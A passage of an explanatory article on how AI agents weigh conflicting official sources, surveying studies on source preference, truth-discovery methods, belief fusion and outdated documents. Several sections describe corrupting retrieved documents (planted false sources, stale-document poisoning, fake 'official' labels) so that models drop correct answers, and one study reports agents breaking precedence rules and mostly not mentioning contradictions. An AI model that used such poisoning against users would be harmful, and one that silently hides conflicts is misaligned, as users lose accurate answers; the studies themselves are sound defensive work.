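With 406 questions, a gap of less than about five points could easily be chance. By that standard, ten of the decision models did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three were level with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Khatri and colleagues also had Gemini 3.8 Flash answer the quarter of questions on which each decision model was least confident. For eight of the 11 models, this combination was statistically level with using Gemini 3.8 Flash for every question, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

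A developer can sort conflicts cheaply, but even the best systems mislabelled about three questions in ten. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%.

The systems also seemed to make little use of publication dates, since removing all of them made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. Khatri and colleagues think the models identify old pages by their content, such as the words "former" or "as of". That would be a weakness with official statistics, because two versions of a table may differ only in their numbers and publication dates.

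Shuffling the sources changed the label for 5.4% to 42.1% of questions, depending on the decision model (9.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash), even though their order should not affect it. Some of those changes are random, since several models gave different labels to identical requests.

CONFLICTS has very little misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues created more by taking 96 questions on which the sources agreed and rewriting one source for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these cases as misinformation, while the decision models labelled between 7.3% and 66.7%. The decision model with the highest rate also labelled 17.7% of the unaltered versions as misinformation. Most of the other decision models gave misinformation a higher probability when a false source was present, even if they chose another label. An agent could recheck the sources when this probability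 is raised.

It is less certain whether predicted labels improve the final answers. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with and without them. When the same model judged the answers, 87.9% were suitable without a label and 91.6% with its own predicted label. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, the figures were 91.1% and 89.7%, and the difference was not significant. Correct labels raised the share of suitable answers to 95.3% under the first judge and 96.8% under the second.

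### Official records and the five types

The five types cover web searches well, and the annotators of CONFLICTS never needed the "other" label. Official records fit them less neatly.

Suppose a survey puts a country's unemployment rate at 4%, counting people who are out of work and looking for a job, while the employment office reports 6%, counting everyone on its register. Both can be correct, so they are complementary. Cattan and colleagues recommend combining such answers, but if the user has to enter one rate on a form, the agent also needs to find out which definition the form uses.

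When a preliminary figure conflicts with a final one, the conflict is classed as outdated information, and the suitable answer is the latest figure. This is usually right, but it fails when the user asks what a firm could have known in July 2025. It also fails if an agent assumes that the newest number replaces all earlier ones. For example, BLS's revisions of −862,000 and −79,000 describe different years, so neither replaces the other.

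An agent that treated the UK's two measures of employees as conflicting findings and summarised both neutrally would leave out the statistics office's advice to use the payroll records.

The conflict over the pensioner's birth year, which is 1960 in one file and 1961 in another, doesn't fit any type well. She has only one birth year, nobody is expressing an opinion, and birth years don't change. That leaves misinformation, for which the recommended response is to ignore the wrong source, but the agent doesn't know which source is wrong.

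Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrustRAG*, include a category for such cases. Their method decides whether a conflict reflects a genuine change over time, a manipulated value on one side, or neither with enough certainty, in which case it stays unresolved. One of their examples is a drug for which a 2015 guideline recommends 50 mg and a 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg. The method scores the explanation that the recommendation really changed as follows:

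S = τ × g

Here τ measures how clearly the text places one value before the other, and g measures how explicitly it connects them through a specific event, such as a revision. Both run from 0 to 1. The method accepts the explanation only if S is at least 0.75 and exceeds the best alternative by at least 0.25. A later date alone is therefore not enough. If the dates are clear (τ = 1) but the text only loosely connects the two doses (g = 0.5), S is 0.5 and the method does not accept that the recommendation changed.

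If the method accepts a change, it keeps both values, and the user's question determines which comes first. If the conflict is unresolved, the method gives the model both values with a warning, and a program rejects any answer that silently picks one. In tests on constructed conflicts, the method scored 79.1% at identifying causes, against 72.2% for the strongest alternative. Its answers were only slightly more accurate, at 81.4% against 80.2%.

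Nie and colleagues deliberately ignore who published each source. An agent working with official records usually knows the publisher and can often look up the definition and revision history, so it should be able to explain more conflicts than their method can.

### Distinctions for official sources

The classification below is the author's untested proposal. It sorts disagreements by what an agent can establish from the records and their metadata.

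| Relationship | How to recognise it | Example | What to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different facts | The metadata differ in measure, population, area, period or adjustment | 26.5% and 22.3% in West Lafayette | The figure that fits the question |
| Versions of one figure | The same publisher gives different values for the same fact on different dates | US job change in June 2025, first +147,000 and later −20,000 | The latest, or the earlier one if the question is about what people knew then |
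| Separate measurements of one quantity | Both figures are current but rest on different source data | US output measured by spending and by income | Both figures, the size of the gap and any advice from the agency |
| Known error | A correction, an original document or arithmetic shows which figure is wrong | The −818,000 for March 2025 on a BLS test page | The correct figure, and the error if the user may have seen it |
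| Unresolved contradiction | Only one entry can be true, and nothing available shows which | Birth years of 1960 and 1961 | Both entries, and what evidence could settle the matter |

An agent should work down the table, because comparing metadata is easier than judging truth, and a program can do much of the comparison. Some disagreements belong in two rows. For example, the UK survey and payroll records define employees slightly differently and also have different errors.

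The first row is the easiest to misuse, since an agent can nearly always find some difference in definition. A difference that explains the gap should produce one in the same direction and of roughly the same size. Freight costs don't explain the gap between Chinese and American trade figures, because they would make the American figure larger, and it is the smaller of the two.

Models already struggle with five types, and these distinctions would be no easier for a model that had only loose passages of text. The proposal therefore depends on agencies supplying metadata and on the agent fetching it. Where metadata is missing, more cases will end up in the last row.

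### How to state a disagreement

When a disagreement affects the answer, the agent should name both sources and say what each one measures and for which period. It should then say which source fits the question, and what remains unexplained. For someone who asks whether the number of employees in the UK is rising, the answer could be:

> The number of employees has probably not risen over the past year. Employers' payroll records show 92,000 fewer employees in the three months to August 2026 than a year earlier. The Labour Force Survey, which interviews households, shows 314,000 more. The Office for National Statistics recommends the payroll records for counting employees and thinks better response to the survey has inflated the growth it shows. It is not clear how much of the gap this explains.

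The answer begins with a conclusion because the statistics office has given a reason to prefer one source. Saying only "Official estimates vary" would not tell the user that the sources disagree even about the direction of change. To be complete, the answer also needs a link and a publication date for each figure.

In the pensioner's case, the agent has no reason to prefer either source and should not suggest that it does:

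> Your pension file gives your birth year as 1960, and the population register gives 1961. Neither record shows why they differ. An original birth certificate might settle it, but the pension office would have to decide.

Mentioning every discrepancy would also be a mistake. Cattan and colleagues examined 40 unsuitable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it often hedged when the sources agreed or when one was merely old. Someone who asks for the current number of US payroll jobs doesn't need the values it replaced. The agent should mention a second figure if it could change what the user does, or if the user has probably seen it elsewhere and would wonder why the answer differs.

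### Provisional figures and readers' trust

Statistical agencies state uncertainty briefly by marking figures as provisional or revised, and some print a margin of error. In early 2019, for instance, UK unemployment was an estimated 119,000 lower than a year before, with a 95% margin of error of ±96,000. The fall could have been as small as 23,000 or as large as 215,000.

A "provisional" label gives no such range, but an agent can often add one from past revisions. For example, when it reports BLS's preliminary revision of −79,000 jobs for March 2026, it could mention that the previous two preliminary estimates overstated the cut by 49,000 and 220,000 jobs, so the final revision might be positive.

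Agencies and developers may worry that readers will trust a number less if they learn it is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people, who each read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate with a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives each group's average trust on a seven-point scale, across all three topics.

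| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either kind of trust. The vague warning lowered trust in the number by a full point. It also slightly lowered trust in the writers, but this second effect did not recur in a follow-up experiment.

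Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, ran a similar test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. Across this test and a second one in the UK, Kerr and colleagues found that a vague warning can lower trust in both the number and its source. But vague wording does not always lower trust in the source. They cite an experiment in which a note similar to a provisional mark, saying that a GDP estimate was "likely to be revised", did not affect it.

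These results support giving numbers rather than general warnings, but they don't fully settle how an agent should report a conflict, because participants saw a single estimate with a range around it. Two official sources that contradict each other might make readers more suspicious, especially if one shows a rise and the other a fall. Lower trust is also not always bad, because readers should rely less on an uncertain number.

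People also had trouble judging how much uncertainty a range represented. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range's width, readers did not see the number as significantly more or less certain. An agent should therefore say how large a gap is relative to the total. The two final revisions for March 2025, −898,000 and −862,000, differ by 36,000 jobs, which is only about 0.02% of US payroll employment.

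### Different answers on different days

An agent can also create a disagreement by answering the same question differently at different times. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, checks for this by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. It began doing so after a trial earlier in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

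Full Fact published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Over ten weeks, staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria were factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

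The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change of policy, and they varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. A handful of their answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Because the benchmark has only 22 questions, it is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are.

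Several models also gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Scotland, while many adults in England pay for them. An agent that found both rules might treat one page as wrong, when they cover different areas. If it found only the English page, it would detect no conflict and could mislead a user in Glasgow. Stating the area along with the rule would help prevent both mistakes.

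The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found similarly wide variation when it tested models on questions about UK public services. Giving the models examples made their answers shorter and less accurate, with more information that the government's website did not support. Developers who add examples to a prompt to get concise, uniform answers may therefore lose accuracy.

Consistency can also conflict with timeliness. The official estimate of American growth in the second quarter of 2026 was revised from 1.5% to 2.2%, so an agent that gave the first figure before the revision and the second after it would have been right both times. Repeating 1.5% after the revision would have been consistent but wrong. If each answer includes the figure's publication date, a user who compares the two can tell whether the official figure changed or the agent is unreliable.

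## Weighing sources that contradict each other

When a woman's pension file gives her birth year as 1960 and the population register gives 1961, an agent can just report both years. But the user may want to know which year is more likely to be right, or the agent may have five sources that split three to two. The agent then needs a rule for how much weight to give each source. Researchers have measured how models choose between sources when they have no such rule.

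### Which sources models prefer without instructions

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of 373 invented people, buildings, events and other things, changing one detail in each pair. For example, two tables might give different nationalities for a woman called Sarah Kim. The models could not know the answer from training, and both values were equally plausible.

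Each model chose between the two values twice, first without any sources and then with a label on each table, such as an invented civil registry or newspaper. The preference for a source is the change in the probability of its answer, A:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when the sources are unlabelled, and 65% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a newspaper, it prefers the government source by 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues also showed the models every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer based on its position in the list.

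Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. This order did not hold when the lower-ranked source appeared more than once. The table shows how far, on average, the models moved away from the government's answer when the social media text changed.

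| Social media evidence | Average shift | Answer the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points | Government |

A second copy of the table from the same user was enough to reverse the models' preference, while a second user had little effect unless the table also appeared twice. The models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of users it came from.

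Most of the 13 models also chose an answer without good reason. When "Can't be answered" was a third option, nine of them gave it a probability below 13%, even with the sources labelled. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%. Training can improve this. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to assess each document and name the type of conflict before answering. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models' score for refusing at the right times rose from at most 0.429 to at least 0.826. However, in the cases where refusing was right, the documents were too weak to support any answer, which is easier to recognise than a contradiction between two credible records.

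Schuster and colleagues also reduced the effect of repetition in one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained a copy to give the same probabilities for a table shown twice as the original gave for a table shown once, and they added an instruction to consider credibility. When a government source conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In most cases, the instruction alone had not restored the original ranking.

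Tests with invented sources miss what models have learned about real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences among real-world sources can sometimes completely override the content, and that simple prompting often fails to correct these preferences. The models Schuster tested are also old by now, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

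*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four somewhat more capable models, with mixed results. It asked them whether claims about invented people were true. The table shows the share of false claims they accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from three outlets | The same three, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
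| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Only the strongest model made full use of the note, and without it that model had accepted most single reports. The experiment also complicates the finding on repetition, because Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, though it had followed a single user's repeated table in Schuster's test. In that test the model chose between two values, while here it judged a single claim. Developers can't assume that a model's response to repetition in one task will carry over to another.

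### Ranking sources in advance

A fixed ranking replaces these habits with an explicit order. For a parking fee, the town's by-law could come first, its website second and all other sources third. Such a ranking is easy to explain to a user, and it works well where the law gives one body the power to set the fact.

A cruder version ranks sources by type. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its kind of source:

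new score = similarity × source score

The method multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a source score, which was 0.90 for government pages and 0.50 for blogs. A government page with a similarity of 0.60 would therefore score 0.54 and rank above a blog with a similarity of 0.80, which would score 0.40. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions. The method was even less effective against documents with false source labels. This matters because a website that publishes invented statistics can also label itself official.

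A ranking by type also can't choose between two government pages, since both get 0.90. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents, and gives most weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most. In 200 factual conflicts, this method picked the source that human judges preferred 82.7% of the time, compared with 75.6% for fixed weights and 78.3% for a model choosing directly. But if two agencies have the same authority score, the formula gives authority a weight of zero and ranks their pages on the other criteria.

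Even a good ranking helps only if the model follows it. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave agents a saved user preference that contradicted a company procedure. For example, the two might give different addresses for the same server. Even when instructed that the procedure took absolute precedence, the two stronger models broke the rule in 3% to 10% of cases, and on some types of conflict the smallest model followed the procedure less often than it did without the instruction. Across all the tests, the agents did not mention the contradiction in 89% of runs. A developer could avoid some of these failures by having an ordinary program apply the ranking before the model sees the documents.

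A strict ranking also does harm when the top source is wrong. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered one statement in a passage to support a false answer, then counted how often models abandoned a correct answer they had given without documents. They tested fifteen systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. On one set of trivia questions, the seven models reached through an API switched to the false answer about 22% of the time when told to put documents first even if the documents seemed mistaken, and about 10% of the time when allowed to rely on their own knowledge.

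For fees, deadlines and benefit rates, an agent should probably still put documents ahead of its memory. The answers to trivia questions rarely change, so a model's memory of them stays useful, while its memory of a fee may be several years old. But the result suggests that when a document contradicts an agent's memory, the agent should look for a second source, even if it ends up following the document.

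### Estimating reliability from agreement

Without a ranking, an agent can try to infer which sources are reliable from how often they agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979, for cases where several doctors had recorded different answers from the same patient. In its simplest form, each source has a single accuracy, r, and the method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the accuracies:

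1. Give every source the same accuracy.
2. For each question, add up the votes for each answer. On a yes-or-no question, a source's vote has the weight ln(r / (1 − r)), so more accurate sources count for more. Convert the totals into probabilities.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose sources A, B and C answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. A disagrees with the other two once, B does so twice and C four times. If the method starts by treating the majority answers as correct, the estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the vote weights are about 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. On the question where A stood alone, its weight of 2.20 exceeds the combined 1.79 of B and C. If the method picks the more likely answer each time, the consensus switches to A's answer. A then agrees with the consensus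 on all ten questions, while B's estimated accuracy falls to 0.7 and C's to 0.5.

Nobody has checked any of the answers in this process. A may well be the best source, but the method would produce the same numbers if B and C had been right on the disputed question.

TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu designed for conflicting websites in the 2000s, uses a similar loop. A website's trustworthiness, t, is the average confidence in its claims. In the basic version, confidence in a claim depends on all the websites that make it:

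confidence = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…(1 − tₙ)

Two websites with a trustworthiness of 0.7 give a claim a confidence of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, which is higher than a single website with a trustworthiness of 0.9 could give it. The full method dampens this growth in confidence because websites copy one another, but it doesn't identify which websites copied.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval method that weights sources by their estimated reliability. In one example, two sources dated a television season to November 2018 and one to November 2017, which was correct. A majority vote chose 2018. The method chose 2017 because it had estimated the third source's reliability at 0.89 and the first two sources' at 0.26 and 0.32.

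The method estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, while fact-checkers put the figure at 16.5%. For a social media account that posted breaking news, the method's estimate was 66.0% and the fact-checkers' figure was 73.8%. The method did best on the politicians because plenty of news articles covered their claims. A town's parking fee rarely has twenty articles about it, so the method would have little to compare.

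Shared errors can make these methods fail completely. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) treated 13 AI agents as sources and had them answer exam questions. Six of the agents used the same weak model, and their errors tended to coincide.

| Method | Correct answers on 160 questions |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% |
| Dawid-Skene | 50.0% |
| TruthFinder | 52.5% |
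| One shared vote for agents with the same underlying model | 71.6% |
| Best single agent, chosen with the help of correct answers | 82.3% |

Dawid-Skene treats agreement among agents as a sign of accuracy. It followed the six agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same program scored 99.2%, compared with 97.8% for a majority vote. The method therefore works when the agents' errors are independent, but a user could not tell from the results alone that it had failed.

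Berti-Equille's correction gives each of the k agents that share a model 1/k of a vote. This helps when the largest group is weaker than the other agents but hurts when it is the strongest. In random mixtures where the largest group was the strongest, the correction did worse than a majority vote 84% of the time. She found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without some known correct answers.

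Using just 20 verified questions to choose the best agent gave an accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for the shared-vote method. Similarly, an office with two conflicting registers could check a random sample of entries against original documents. The office would probably learn more from this than from any analysis of how often the registers agree.

### Four sources against one

How much weight agreeing sources deserve depends heavily on whether they copied one another. For example, suppose four sources, each right 70% of the time, give one answer to a yes-or-no question, and an official source that is right 90% of the time gives the other. Assume that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that the official source's errors are unrelated to those of the four.

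If the four sources are independent, their odds multiply:

(0.7/0.3)⁴ ÷ (0.9/0.1) = 29.6 ÷ 9 ≈ 3.3

Their answer is therefore about 3.3 times as likely as the official one. If three of them copied the fourth, they supply only one source's worth of evidence:

(0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.7/0.3) = 9 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 3.9

The official answer is now about 3.9 times as likely as theirs, although the agent has the same five documents in front of it.

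| Independent sources among the four | More likely answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official | 3.9 to 1 |
| 2 | Official | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | The other | 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 | The other | 3.3 to 1 |

An official source would need an accuracy of about 97% to outweigh four independent ones, so the calculation doesn't support always trusting official sources over others that disagree. Like precision weighting, the calculation requires knowing how accurate the sources are and whether they share errors.

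The agent usually doesn't know whether the four sources copied one another. Suppose they either all repeat one original or are all independent. If the agent, before reading them, puts the chance of copying above about 8%, the official answer is more likely to be correct. The threshold is so low because agreement is itself evidence of copying. Four independent sources with 70% accuracy would all give the same answer only about a quarter of the time, whereas copies always would.

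Copying is common enough to be a serious concern. In 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, which they consider a lower bound. Their software, which compared wording, caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten.

Where the wording gives no clue, an agent has to check where the evidence came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats two sources as independent if they rest on separate acts of gathering evidence, such as different interviews, measurements or datasets. An article that summarises other reports adds no independent evidence. By this test, a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure and the same figure in FRED count as one source. The Bureau also publishes results from both its payroll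 survey and the tax records it uses to check that survey, but these count as two sources because the data were gathered separately.

The agent should do this grouping before the model weighs the evidence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave models the same 160 words either as one record or as four. Splitting evidence from a single source into four records raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. A program that cuts web pages into passages can therefore give the longest page the most weight, because it produces the most passages.

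Removing duplicate reports helps models reject copied false claims, with a modest loss of true ones. When Metales and colleagues showed models only one report from each chain of copies in a simulated news stream, the share of copied false claims the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims they accepted fell by an average of at most 4.2 points.

### Keeping a contradiction visible

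All the methods so far select an answer. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, also tracks what the evidence leaves undecided. For each source, it divides one unit of belief among the possible answers and "don't know".

Suppose the pension file puts 0.8 on 1960 and 0.2 on "don't know", and the register puts 0.8 on 1961 and 0.2 on "don't know". Multiplying the two sets of numbers gives three parts:

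- Conflict, K: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Support for each year: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Shared ignorance, h: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The traditional rule discards the conflict, K, and divides everything else by 1 − K, or 0.36. This leaves "don't know" at 0.11, so combining two sources that directly contradict each other leaves less doubt than either source did alone.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, instead move a share of the conflict, λ, into "don't know":

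don't know = h + λK

The answers then divide what remains in proportion to their support. The system answers directly if "don't know" is below 0.35, explains the disagreement between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer above that. With the two birth years, the choice of rule changes the response completely:

| Rule | 1960 | 1961 | Don't know | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | Answers directly |
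| λ = 0.6, the default | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Explains the disagreement |
| λ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | Declines to answer |

Hossain and colleagues tested the method on questions with ambiguous or contradictory documents. Unsupported claims appeared in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for the best existing system they tested. The method properly acknowledged and summarised 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2% for the existing system, but it still mishandled nearly half. The traditional rule did no better than the existing system on either measure. On ordinary questions, the new method was about as accurate as the existing system, at 53.8% against 54.1%.

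The result of the published formula also depends on the order in which the system combines the sources, a flaw that affects exactly the cases the formula is meant for. Suppose a third record, from a hospital, also puts 0.8 on 1960. If the system combines the two records for 1960 first and then adds the register, "don't know" comes to 0.47 and the system explains the disagreement. If it combines the pension file and the register first and then adds the hospital record, "don't know" comes to 0.22 and the system answers "1960" directly. The average conflict between pairs of sources doesn't depend on the order. Hossain and colleagues calculate it only as a diagnostic, but a developer could also use it to decide whether the system should mention a disagreement.

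Belief fusion doesn't account for copying either. If the hospital copied the birth year from the pension file, the formula still counts the hospital's record as new evidence. Hossain and colleagues treat all passages as equally reliable and suggest adding credibility and provenance in future work.

### Whether official status should decide

Because the statistical methods fail so easily, an agent might do better to prefer the official source whenever there is one. An official body has to answer for its figures, and a user who finds a mistake knows where to report it. Statistical agencies publish their methods, so outsiders can examine how they produced a number. They also correct errors under stated procedures, while a website that copied the wrong figure may keep it for years. Many users need the official figure anyway, because a tax office or court will apply it.

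These reasons justify a strong starting preference for official sources, but that preference doesn't settle every case. It doesn't help when official bodies contradict each other, as American and Chinese customs do over Chinese exports to the United States. It also fails when the official source is wrong. Correction procedures help only after somebody notices the mistake, and an agent that dismisses every outside source makes that less likely.

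Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they raise two further objections. Interest groups can capture or lobby an institution, and people with little power may know things about their own situation that the official account leaves out. A resident may know that a street floods every winter, for example, before any agency has surveyed it.

Political pressure is the hardest objection to assess from outside. On 1 August 2025, for example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later, President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said the numbers had been rigged to make him look bad, but gave no evidence. His officials also argued that the Bureau needed new leadership because its revisions were so large. When the Bureau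 announced in September that it had probably overcounted jobs by 911,000, the White House took this as proof that the agency was broken.

William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He and other critics pointed out that career staff produce the figures and the commissioner sees them only after they are finished. They also warned that the dismissal would damage trust in future figures, since a successor might fear publishing bad news.

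The complaint about accuracy has some basis, because early estimates had been unusually far off, but the accusation of rigging does not fit the later data. The August release cut the estimated job gain for June from 147,000 to 14,000, and later releases revised it to a loss, so the revision that angered the president had moved the figure in the right direction.

The Bureau also kept publishing unwelcome numbers. In February 2026, it cut its estimate of 2025 job growth by more than two thirds. That is reassuring, although it doesn't rule out pressure on later figures or on decisions about what to measure.

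In Argentina, interference distorted the official inflation figures. After the government replaced staff who worked on the consumer price index in 2007, the statistical office for years reported inflation far below the estimates of private economists and some provinces. The IMF censured the country in 2013. An agent that always put the national office first would have repeated the wrong inflation rate throughout that period. People who had collected prices separately provided better evidence than outlets that merely doubted the official number.

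An agent should therefore not lower its trust in an agency just because a politician has attacked it. The agent has better reason to if the agency stops publishing its methods, if staff report interference, or if several independent measurements move away from the official one in the same direction. Even then, it should doubt only the affected series. For example, problems with Argentina's price index were no reason to distrust its land registers.

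### Authority for each fact

An agent needs to identify what gives a source authority over a particular fact, because "official" only describes the publisher. Sometimes an official body's decision creates the fact. A town's parking fee is whatever the town has validly set, so a newspaper that reports a different figure is wrong. In other cases the body only measures or records something that exists independently, and better evidence can show that the record is mistaken.

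| Fact | Source to start with | What could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a parking permit | The town's current by-law | A later decision by the town, or a court ruling against the by-law |
| Inflation rate for raising a pension | The index named in the pension law | Only a correction or a change in the law, even if another index measures prices better |
| Change in the number of UK employees | Payroll records, which the statistics office recommends | Evidence of a fault in the records |
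| Goods sent from the United States to Canada | Canadian import records | Evidence of false customs declarations |
| A person's year of birth | The register that the law makes responsible | An original certificate, through the register's correction procedure |

A public body can have authority over one fact on a page but not another. A town's website is the right source for the town's parking fee, but if it also gives the national speed limit, the town is only repeating somebody else's rule. An agent that assigned the website a single reliability score would miss this difference.

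For the woman with two birth years, the legal and factual questions can have different answers. The law may require offices to use the register's 1961 until someone corrects it, while an original birth certificate that says 1960 would be better evidence of when she was born. If the agent finds both, it should tell her which year the offices will use and which year the certificate supports, so that she knows what correction to request.

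## Detecting sources that are out of date

A town's by-law is the right source for its parking fee, but an agent may find several versions of that by-law, all of them genuine. The agent has to use the version that applied at the time the user is asking about.

A source is stale for a question when its validity period does not cover the time asked about. The validity period is the span of time during which a rule, record or recommendation applies. If it starts at s and ends at e, and the question concerns time t, the source is stale when:

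t < s or t ≥ e

The age of the source doesn't matter in this test. A by-law from 2023 is the right source for a dispute over a permit bought that year. A help page posted this morning is stale for a question about today's fee if it repeats a price that the town abolished last year. A by-law that takes effect next January is also stale for today's question, although it may be the newest document the agent finds. Similarly, an old vintage of a statistic is the right one for a question about what people knew at the time.

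Individual clauses in a document often have their own conditions for validity. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university where students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules, so both the old and new rules apply on the same day, to different students. In another of its examples, a university allowed pass/fail grading only during the COVID-19 pandemic, so that clause applies to autumn 2020 but not to most other terms.

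### How an outdated document spoils a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of official guidance and law: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

They asked each model a question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated item in the prompt, a line that gave the year and the old recommendation. Their measure of the damage is:

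P = questions the model then gets wrong / questions it first answered correctly

The denominator leaves out questions the model could not answer in the first place, so P measures only the harm the document caused. The table shows P for two small models on medical questions.

| What the prompt said about the document | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it came from a certain year | 30% | 37% |
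| That it was the "most current" documentation | 34% | 61% |
| Its year, with an instruction to follow it over prior knowledge | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current", with the same instruction | 66% | 76% |

The models gave up about a third of their correct answers even when they weren't told to trust the document, and roughly twice as many when they were told to. A developer might well include such an instruction to stop a model from relying on old training data.

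With the instruction, P ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and the subjects tested. It was lowest in software and highest in medicine, and larger models did not do consistently better. GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently under the same instruction. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

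When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the up-to-date document instead, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. The models can use documents, but they follow outdated ones almost as readily as current ones.

An agent's memory is less reliable for recent changes, so these results don't mean that it should prefer memory to documents. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every long-settled medical question from memory but only 87% of the recent ones, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 97% to 61%. An agent most needs a document when information has changed recently, which is also when it is most likely to find an outdated one.

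These percentages don't measure error rates for real assistants, because the documents were a single line long and nothing in the prompt contradicted them, whereas a search usually returns several pages. The 30% and 37% figures come from 53 and 51 questions, respectively, put to models from 2024. P also counts unclear answers as wrong.

### A date is not an end date

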